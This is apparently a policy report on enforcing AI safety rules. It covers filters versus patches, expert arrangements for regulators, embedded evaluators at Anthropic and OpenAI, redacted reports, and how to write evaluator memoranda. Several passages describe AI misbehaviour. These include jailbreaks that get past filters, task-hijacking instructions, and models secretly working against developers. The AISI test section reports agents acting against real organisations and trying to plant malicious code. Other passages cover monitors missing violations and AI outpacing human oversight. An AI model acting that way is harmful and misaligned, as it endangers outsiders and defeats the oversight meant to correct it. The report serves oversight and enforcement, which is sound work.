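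An open reporting system can also attract more reports than anyone can check. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of flaws after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. A coordination centre would need enough specialists to reject bad reports and a way to keep dangerous details out of the reports it makes public.

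A list of flaws records only successful attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI developers to share what they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. A registry of AI capabilities would need the same information, because without it a reader can't tell whether there were ten failed attempts or 10,000.

### What would count as a patch?

Under the criteria CISA adopted in 2021, a flaw goes on its list only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear action that fixes it. A dangerous AI capability would often not meet the last criterion. The ability to find software flaws, for example, is useful to defenders, so a developer may not want to remove it. Researchers also don't have a dependable way to remove one ability from a model without harming others.

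If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the closest thing to a patch is a better safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with an attack, or a limit on who may use the model. Software patches usually have version numbers, so an inspector who finds the right version on a machine can be fairly sure that the known flaw is gone. An enforcer can also check when a developer installed a filter, but that doesn't show that the filter works, because it might stop the exact prompt in a report and let through a reworded one. The duty would therefore have to include a new test. For example, it could require an outside evaluator to make 299 varied and independent attempts to get past the filter by a certain date, all without success, which is enough to rule out a 1% success rate for attempts of that kind. The developer should also search its logs for earlier misuse, because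 a filter can't take back what users have already learned, just as a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already in a network.

The developer can also withdraw a hosted model completely. It can't do that once it has published the weights, and people with modest resources can train away a copy's safeguards. Log4j is a partial precedent, since the US Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer", according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks*. But the owners of those copies are the potential victims, so they have a reason to install a fix, while someone who wants to misuse a model has a reason to refuse one.

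Any duty with a deadline would then have to fall on the people who own what the model could attack. When Anthropic found the weakness in HAWK, it told HAWK's designers in June, and they withdrew the scheme within 17 hours of the public announcement in July, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. Claude could still find such weaknesses, but nobody had deployed HAWK, and nobody would after the withdrawal. For a model that can break into company networks, the equivalent is to require banks and hospitals to fix the flaws it exploits by a set date, which a supervisor can check with existing tools. With biological weapons, the vulnerability is in the human body and there may be no way to patch it, though governments can make an attack harder by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

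## The experts who stand between evaluators and enforcers

An inspector can check whether a bank has installed a listed software patch because specialists have already compiled the list. No such list exists for dangerous AI capabilities, so an enforcer who wants to know whether a developer tested its model properly needs an expert to examine that test. The enforcer can employ an expert, borrow one, or rely on one someone else chose. The choice affects how much the expert sees and how freely they can report it.

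### Who chooses, who pays and who answers for mistakes

| Arrangement | Who chooses the expert | Who pays | Who sees the raw data | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The authority | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The authority's staff, as far as its powers reach | The authority |
| Borrowing from another agency | The two agencies | Usually the authority that asked | The borrowed staff | The lending agency for its report, the authority for its decision |
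| Standing panel | The authority, usually for a fixed term | The authority | Often nobody on the panel, which may work from summaries | The authority, since the panel only advises |
| Commissioned expert | The authority | The authority | The expert, under a duty of confidentiality | The expert under the contract, the authority for its decision |
| Audit paid for by the firm | The firm, sometimes with the authority's approval | The firm | The auditor; the authority may get only a report | The auditor under the contract, the firm for obeying the law |
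| Court-appointed expert | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | In US civil cases, usually the parties | The expert, and normally both sides | The expert, under cross-examination |

Hiring experts gives an authority the most control, but it has to compete with AI companies for them. Audits cost the authority almost nothing but give the audited firm the most influence. A court-appointed expert is probably the hardest for either side to dismiss as partisan, but is appointed only after a case has begun. In the American litigation over silicone breast implants, a judge appointed four scientists in 1996, who took about two years to report that the evidence did not link implants to diseases of the immune system.

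### NASA and Toyota's throttles

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars in the United States because the accelerator pedal could stick or be trapped by a floor mat. Many drivers and members of Congress suspected the electronic throttle instead. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had few specialists in electronics or software, so it asked NASA for help. NASA's engineers had long experience of looking for faults in complex electronics, though they did not specialise in cars. Over about ten months they studied more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference to see if the throttle would open.

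They found no electronic fault that could cause dangerous acceleration at high speed. But they warned in their report that this lack of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complicated software was free of errors. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, nevertheless treated the failure to find a fault as proof that there was none. Presenting the results in February 2011, he announced that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause.

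The experts also depended on what Toyota told them. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard from Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied the code for far longer than NASA had, on behalf of a crash victim and the family of another. Barr testified that NASA had believed the car's main memory could detect and correct certain errors, when the model in the crash had no such protection. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before jurors could add punitive damages. The case shows that an expert working for a company's opponents, with more time and the same code, may find things a neutral expert missed. The verdict does not prove that NASA's conclusion was wrong, since nobody could show directly what the software had done in that crash.

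NHTSA was able to penalise Toyota before NASA's engineers had finished their work. In 2010 it obtained $48.8 million in fines, mostly because Toyota had been too slow to report or recall defective cars. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge and admitted misleading customers about the mats and pedals. Both cases depended on what the company knew and when. A National Academies committee still found it troubling that NHTSA could not convincingly answer questions about electronics, and advised it to set up a standing panel of outside specialists.

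### The Commission's algorithm centre

In April 2023, as it began enforcing the Digital Services Act, the European Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in Seville, with plans for about 30 staff. ECAT is part of the Commission's own research service, and its data scientists and social scientists help the enforcement team read platforms' risk assessments, question their engineers and test their recommendation systems. The Commission's lawyers can consult the same experts for years, which NHTSA could not do with NASA.

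So far, enforcement has gone further on simpler questions. In December 2025, two years after opening its case against X, the Commission fined the company €120 million for a misleading "verified" badge, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers, all of which an outsider could largely observe. The investigation into how X's algorithms spread illegal content was still going on. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, a conclusion that relies much more on technical and behavioural evidence. It is hard to tell how much ECAT contributed to either case, because its advice usually stays in the Commission's internal files.

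Large platforms pay for this supervision through an annual fee capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act has no equivalent fee, so the AI Office must compete for money within the EU budget.

### Reports that British regulators order

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, British financial regulators can require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant. The firm can hire someone the regulator approves, or the regulator can appoint someone itself. The firm pays in both cases, but the regulator sets the questions and receives the report, so the firm loses much of the influence it usually has over an auditor it pays.

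In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority used this power to examine how the bank RBS had treated struggling small businesses. The consultancy Promontory reviewed a sample of 207 cases and reported in 2016 that inappropriate treatment had been widespread. RBS set aside about £400 million for refunds and compensation. Parliament's Treasury Committee later published the full report, which the regulator had not wanted to release. In 2018 the regulator decided that it could not discipline the bank, because lending to businesses of this kind was mostly outside its rules. An enforcer who commissions a report on an AI model used only by its developer's staff could likewise establish the facts and then find that the law does not cover them.

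Promontory's record also shows the danger of letting firms pay the experts who report on them. In 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services accused Promontory of softening reports about another client, the bank Standard Chartered. Promontory paid $15 million and accepted a six-month restriction on new work of that kind in New York. The same department will soon receive New York's AI incident reports.

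Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. If developers choose their own auditors, these audits will be weaker than a skilled-person report, since a strict auditor may lose next year's contract. The state could adopt the British safeguard of approving each auditor and receiving the full report.

The European Commission would need clear legal authority to copy the whole arrangement. In its 2007 Microsoft judgment, the EU's General Court objected to a monitoring trustee with its own access to the company's staff and source code, partly because Microsoft had to pay for the trustee. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate a model, but it does not require developers to pay them.

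### How many specialists the authorities have

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 140 planned in 2024; more than 125 in 2025 | €46.5 million at its launch in 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year in 2025 |
| CAISI, the US testing institute, under its earlier name | A small team within NIST | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 |

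The AI Office's staff total includes many people who promote European AI or write policy, and only some who assess models. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for outside technical help with AI safety. AISI has the largest technical team of the three but no enforcement powers.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since autumn 2026, the closest outside scrutiny of frontier developers has come from evaluators the developers invited in. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR has six people at Anthropic using company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez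 Anthropic*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. In November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come mainly from the assessors' announcements and OpenAI's, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Notable conditions |
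|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | METR sets the priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has only preliminary agreement |
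| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some lessons |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that this kind of work has no standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

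Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. But a bank can't send its supervisor away or decide what the supervisor may look at. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. An earlier METR project gives this objection some support. About two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A regulator with the power to demand information could have insisted on the check.

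### Can a redacted report be evidence?

METR's team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Readers can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, to keep confidential information from helping its competitors. Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the text said so. The speed of a company's research is probably more sensitive than the misbehaviour of its models.

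The published version of such a report is weak proof by itself, and in a US federal court the other side could normally demand the data behind it. An agency holding its own hearing has more freedom to accept evidence without the underlying data, as *Biestek* showed, but the expert in that case withheld data to protect clients who were not involved in the dispute. A developer that withheld evidence about itself would deserve much less benefit of the doubt, especially if it cited the report to prove that its model was safe.

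Redactions matter less to an enforcer with legal powers, because a private agreement about publication doesn't normally override a subpoena or a formal request from the Commission. NHTSA had NASA's full report on Toyota but blacked out trade secrets in the public copy. An enforcer can use the published version to decide what to ask for. METR, for example, included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an investigator already knows who will have an unredacted copy.

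A developer can distort a result without removing any conclusion. Suppose an assessor runs a simulated attack 30 times and the model succeeds three times. The developer might ask to withhold the three successful transcripts because they would help attackers. That is a sensible reason, but a reader would then see only the 27 failures. The assessor should keep the right to publish the counts even when the details are dangerous. As another safeguard, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report and judged both the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them.

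Two of the conditions at OpenAI would block publication of evidence that enforcers particularly want. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, and a model of that kind had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently, and a negligence case depends heavily on what employees knew. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so an investigator at least knows whom to question. If OpenAI confirms a statement that later proves false, the enforcer can use that dated confirmation against the company.

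OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is ordinary practice for software flaws. But delaying publication should not delay a legally required incident report, and an assessor's message could show when the 72-hour reporting period in New York or Illinois began.

### Independence in a small field

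Under its implementing regulation of July 2026, the European Commission must consider whether an expert it appoints to test a model shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert's earlier work for the Commission. The expert declares any interests. The developer can object, but the Commission may dismiss them on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert is unqualified or not independent.

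The Commission normally finds experts through an open call and can keep a list for later cases. It can also appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly. Appointing them this way would be quick after the panel has sent an alert about a model, but the developer might complain that someone who voted for the alert is now testing whether it was justified.

These rules require the Commission to consider past contracts but do not automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban would leave few candidates, because evaluators usually learn how to test frontier models by working with the companies that build them. METR, for example, has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

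The AI Office is separately developing a way to score the evaluators developers hire to meet their own duties under the AI Act. Nineteen organisations discussed its proposal in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An evaluator would need relevant expertise and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The Commission's June invitation, *Call for participants* (2026), excluded the Commission's own appointed experts from this work. A workshop in January 2027 will consider open questions about embedded evaluators, including who should grade them, how long a developer may delay publication and whether individuals should rotate, according to the November invitation, also titled *Call for participants*.

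An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still have less obvious conflicts of interest. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research speed, apart from free use of the models. But one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that financial auditors would have to withdraw in similar circumstances.

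Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds comparable gaps in AEF-1, a standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI. A developer could also buy its assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

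None of this proves that particular findings are biased. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk from automating research, and told the company that its evidence was inadequate. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since. An evaluator mainly worried about keeping its access could easily have used that agreement as an excuse to leave out the criticism. An enforcer could reduce the remaining doubt by choosing the assessor itself, paying for the assessment from a fee on all developers, and barring the assessor from taking a job with the developer for a year or two afterwards.

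### When the evaluator causes the incident

An evaluator can also do harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in ten of 122 runs, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human reviewer caught. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that sometimes only a person's vigilance had separated success from failure.

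AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. It had no live monitoring designed for the test. In some runs it had also set up the task incorrectly, so success appeared to require the agent to go beyond the intended limits. Such a mistake affects public safety and also the measurement, because those runs no longer tested what the designers intended.

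AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and others affected. It plans to have METR conduct an independent review. That is better than AISI investigating itself, but it means one leading evaluator will judge another when the two may need each other's cooperation. METR has also had security problems. It disclosed that attackers stole an access key in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information (METR, 2026).

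A developer whose model did the same thing could face questions from the AI Office or a state attorney general, whereas a government institute mostly answers to ministers and Parliament, and a nonprofit to its board and funders. The EU regulation partly fills this gap for experts the Commission appoints. The Commission must check their security arrangements beforehand and can dismiss them if they fail to protect confidential information. The regulation contains no similar check on whether their tests could harm outsiders.

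### Knowing when a borrowed expert is wrong

A serious objection to relying on these experts is that an official who can't judge a test may be equally unable to judge the person explaining it. In the Toyota case, NHTSA had no easy way to discover that NASA might have misunderstood the car's memory, and the problem came to light only because a plaintiff hired someone to look again.

The objection is strongest where specialists have no agreed method. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of how people could lose control of AI is too immature for auditors to "verify" much, and that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on experts' private judgement. An enforcer should therefore trust a borrowed expert's report of a successful attack, which can be confirmed from a log, more than the expert's forecast of how a future model will behave.

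Non-experts can find some errors. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR noticed that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Any careful reader with the original responses could have noticed this too.

Other disputes that look technical are about values. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that when OpenAI's Astra refused a task in a capability test, the company counted the refusal as a success. This avoided mistaking an unwilling model for an incapable one, but may have exaggerated the model's ability. An expert can explain the consequences, but an official is just as entitled to decide which mistake would be worse. Martino Lena wants regulators to keep a public list of such choices and make developers explain each one. Otherwise, even with more experts, regulators would still be grading models against the developers'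 own standards.

An enforcer can also ask for a second opinion, though its value depends on how different the two experts are. If each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw in a test and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if half of each expert's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same false information from the developer, both will miss it about 11% of the time. Two evaluators who trained together, use the same tools and rely on the same company briefing may provide little more protection than one. A specialist from another field, as NASA's engineers were when they examined cars, might add more, as long as somebody checks what the company tells them.

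## Writing the hand-off document

A hand-off document is the report or memorandum in which an evaluator gives a technical finding to an enforcer. The first official to read it may never meet the people who ran the test. If the case goes further, a judge and the developer's lawyers will also read it, perhaps years later. Even an independent expert with full access can mislead these readers by explaining a sound result badly.

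The rules for expert witnesses in English civil courts are a useful starting point. Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules and its practice direction require these witnesses to summarise their conclusions, state the substance of their instructions and disclose any caveats to their opinion. Where specialists disagree, the witness must set out the range of opinion and give reasons for their own. A document for an enforcer needs a little more, because the reader must decide what to do next.

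### A sample memorandum

The sample below concerns the developer that published "Our model cannot carry out this attack" after ten failed attempts. The enforcer has asked an outside evaluator whether the statement was false.

| Part | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can carry out this attack. It took over the simulated network in three of 20 attempts. |
| Legal element | You asked whether the developer's statement was false. Our result is evidence on that question only. It does not show what the developer knew when it made the statement. |
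| Test conditions | We tested version 4.1 with its safeguards off, using our own tools. The network was small and simulated, and nobody was defending it. We chose the number of attempts beforehand and report all of them. The developer made ten attempts with different tools. |
| Uncertainty | Any success rate from 3% to 38% is consistent with our result. The developer's ten failures do not contradict it. |
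| Strongest contrary reading | Our tools may be better than those most attackers have. If so, the developer's failures may be a better guide to what most attackers could do. We have not tested this. |
| What would change our conclusion | We would withdraw the claim if the logs showed that a setup error had given the model its access. If the model failed 299 attempts with ordinary tools, we would conclude that it rarely succeeds without ours. |
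| Decisions | This result is a good reason to request the developer's test plan and complete logs, and to pay for a larger test. It cannot support an estimate of losses, or a conclusion about the version on sale with its safeguards on. |

The claim is deliberately narrow. Anyone with the logs can check it, and it stays true whatever the success rate turns out to be.

The contrary reading should be the one the developer's own engineers would give. If the evaluator picks a weak objection and answers it, the enforcer will be unprepared for the strong one. The evaluator can easily find the strong one by sending the developer a draft and asking for corrections, as long as the developer can't veto the text.

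A poor memorandum could use the same facts and be much shorter. Each of its sentences appears below with its main fault.

| Sentence in the poor version | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Independent testing has confirmed that the model can hack corporate networks." | Overstates the result. The evaluator tested one small simulated network with no defenders. |
| "It succeeds 15% of the time." | Overstates the precision. Three successes in 20 can't fix the rate that closely, and other tools might produce a different one. |
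| "The developer's own testing failed to detect this." | Hides a condition. The developer used different tools, and could also have missed the ability by chance. |
| "The developer therefore misled the public and breached SB 53." | Overstates the evidence. The evaluator knows nothing about the developer's good faith. |
| "The usual limitations of AI evaluations apply." | Hides conditions. The reader can't learn from this that the safeguards were off. |
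| "We find these results highly concerning and recommend appropriate action." | Leaves the reader unable to act. It suggests no decision, no records to request and no further test. |

The 15% figure is probably the easiest of these faults to miss, because the arithmetic is correct. If an official repeated it in a formal decision, the developer could run the test again with other tools, get 4%, and argue that the decision was based on a mistake. The second test would still support the claim that the model can carry out the attack.

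### Leaving the legal conclusion to the enforcer

In the good version, the evaluator connects the result to one legal element but doesn't decide whether the developer broke the law. The other elements, such as whether the error was material, depend mostly on records that the evaluator hasn't seen.

A legal conclusion also gives the developer's lawyers a way to attack the science. If they can show that the evaluator misread the statute, they can suggest that the testing was equally careless. In US federal courts, Rule 704 allows experts to give opinions on the ultimate issue in a case, but judges often exclude testimony that merely tells the jury what to decide. In a criminal trial, the rule bars experts from saying whether the defendant had the mental state the crime requires.

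Evaluators can draw legal conclusions without noticing, because words like "negligent", "material" and "catastrophic" have legal meanings. If a developer claimed that a model lacks an ability after testing it only ten times, an evaluator could write that competent testers would normally make far more attempts before claiming this, instead of calling the developer negligent. The enforcer can then use that technical opinion to argue that the developer's claim was unreasonable.

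An official may find this frustrating. An expert who has read every log and still won't say whether the company did wrong can seem evasive. The official can get a more useful answer by asking a more specific question, since "Is this model dangerous?" leaves the evaluator to guess which danger is legally relevant. CSIS lists six things that a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure, and an enforcer could turn them into questions:

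- What is the harmful outcome, and at what point does it become feasible?
- Who is the attacker, and what do they already have?
- Which obstacle does the model remove or weaken?
- How does this change the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of the harm, or the expertise it requires?
- What human help and physical constraints remain?
- Does the same ability also help defenders?

For the simulated attack, the enforcer might ask whether a small criminal group could use the model, along with tools it could buy, to take over a poorly defended hospital network. The enforcer can't answer that question from either test, and is better off learning this before writing a decision.

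### Words for probability

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible, later asked colleagues what odds they had meant. Kent recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the phrase.

US intelligence agencies now use a fixed scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has its own.

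| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC) or almost certain (US) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC) or roughly even chance (US) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC) or almost no chance (US) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

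An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the American scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. An evaluator who writes "likely" therefore has to say which scale they are using or, preferably, give the number.

The directive also tells analysts not to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Confidence concerns the quality of the evidence. An evaluator might think it very unlikely that a model could shut down a power grid. The evaluator might also have low confidence in that judgement, because nobody has tested the model on anything like a grid. Analysts must also distinguish information from their assumptions and judgements. The sample memorandum does this by separating the result from its contrary reading.

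Defining probability words somewhere in a report is not enough. For *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities they conveyed. The answers differed significantly from the panel's definitions, even among volunteers who had those definitions in front of them.

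*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the exercise with 10,792 people in 24 countries. Participants generally understood the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. When the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", their answers moved closer to the panel's meaning, though many still fell outside the range.

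If officials read the same way, they will underestimate the probability of dangers that an evaluator calls "very likely" and overestimate the probability of those called "very unlikely". The participants were members of the public reading about climate change, but nothing suggests that lawyers would interpret these phrases more accurately.

Evaluators may worry that admitting uncertainty will make officials trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read factual claims on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others were told in words that it might be higher or lower.

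People in these experiments noticed the uncertainty when they were told about it, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. An evaluator who writes "between 3% and 38%" should therefore lose less trust than one who writes "this estimate is subject to some uncertainty", and the range is also far more useful. Nobody in the experiments was trying to discredit the source, as a developer's lawyer would, but the lawyer could do more damage if the evaluator had left out the range.

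### CAISI on DeepSeek

In autumn 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. GovConExec reports that the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

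The security results are the most relevant to an enforcer. In one test, CAISI made malicious requests using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests and the American models with 8%. A non-specialist can use the DeepSeek figure because the American one is given for comparison. Both figures measure the strength of the safeguards, though, and a model that agrees to help with an attack may still give useless advice.

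In another test, one DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions that hijacked its task. By itself, this ratio is much less informative, because it would be the same whether the rates were 1% and 12% or 8% and 96%. An official deciding whether to let staff use the model might accept a 12% rate but not a 96% one.

Other findings have little to do with safety. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones, and that downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The announcement described low adoption as a shortcoming but also warned of a rapid rise in use. Adoption can be low and still rise quickly, but neither fact is evidence of whether a model is safe.

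Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, gave the bluntest advice, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Tests of three models from one Chinese company can't support a conclusion about all foreign AI, which would include French and Canadian models. Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no backdoor or secret data transfer and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat.

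The politics give a reader good reason to look for a similar result from an evaluator outside the US government and to treat the measurements separately from the advice, but they don't make the 94% figure wrong.

CAISI warned that the shortcomings "may pose risks" to application developers, consumers and national security. CAISI's readers have different decisions to make. A software company might add its own filters, while a defence ministry might ban the models. An enforcer might use the jailbreaking result against a company that promised customers its DeepSeek-based chatbot resisted misuse, but would first have to test that chatbot with the company's filters in place.

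### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* for a single non-specialist reader in November 2026. They warned that, unless something changes, AI's capabilities may soon exceed people's "ability to oversee and control" it, but added in the same sentence that they remained "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

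The evidence is strongest on the speed of progress. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that, by Anthropic's own figures, AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

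The evidence on oversight is harder to interpret. The directors wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Faisal also cites an AISI evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed transcripts for safety violations. It missed known violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning of the model under review. A non-specialist would want to know whether these are percentages of all the transcripts or only of those that contained a violation, and why seeing the reasoning made the reviewer worse. Two percentages from one evaluation also don't show a trend, so the claim that oversight will fall behind is still largely a forecast.

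"Could" and "highly uncertain" are also compatible with almost any probability. If the directors had no sound basis for a number, they could have helped most by describing what they expected to see in the next year if they were right, and what would persuade them that they were wrong.

After reading from the letter, Burnham told the committee that AI that builds better AI without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, these are the prime minister's own words. But The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed them to the letter, so within hours a politician's interpretation was reported as an AISI finding. The directors had put their uncertainty in the same sentence as their main warning, and both Reuters and Faisal quoted the two together.

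*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the letter as a briefing on the growing risks. Burnham responded by creating a Cabinet committee on AI and proposing an international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. A plausible and serious risk is enough to justify steps like these. The letter would be of little use in a case against a particular developer, because its central claim is about the direction of the whole field.

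### Evidence that can't be published

CSIS wants developers to disclose enough about their methods for an audit without helping anyone misuse a model or steal intellectual property. An evaluator can do the same by grouping the evidence by who may see it.

| Document | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | The seven parts of the memorandum, with every count, and a list of what the evaluator withheld and why |
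| Commercial annex | The enforcer, the developer and, if necessary, a court | The developer's code, internal messages and test plans |
| Hazard annex | Named specialists, in a secure place | Working attacks, dangerous biological details and reusable test questions |

Trade secrets and hazardous details need separate annexes because different people can safely read them. A lawyer at the enforcer may need the developer's emails but doesn't need a working attack. The summary should be accurate enough by itself that reading an annex wouldn't change a careful reader's view of the main claim.

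An enforcer should check its disclosure laws before promising secrecy. The US Freedom of Information Act, for example, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but an evaluator's own biology questions may not qualify and may need a different exemption. The developer has to be able to answer the evidence against it. Most of the hazard annex will come from the developer's own model, so showing the developer the transcripts adds little danger. The evaluator's unused test questions should stay hidden from the developer, so an independent expert may have to examine them on the developer's behalf.

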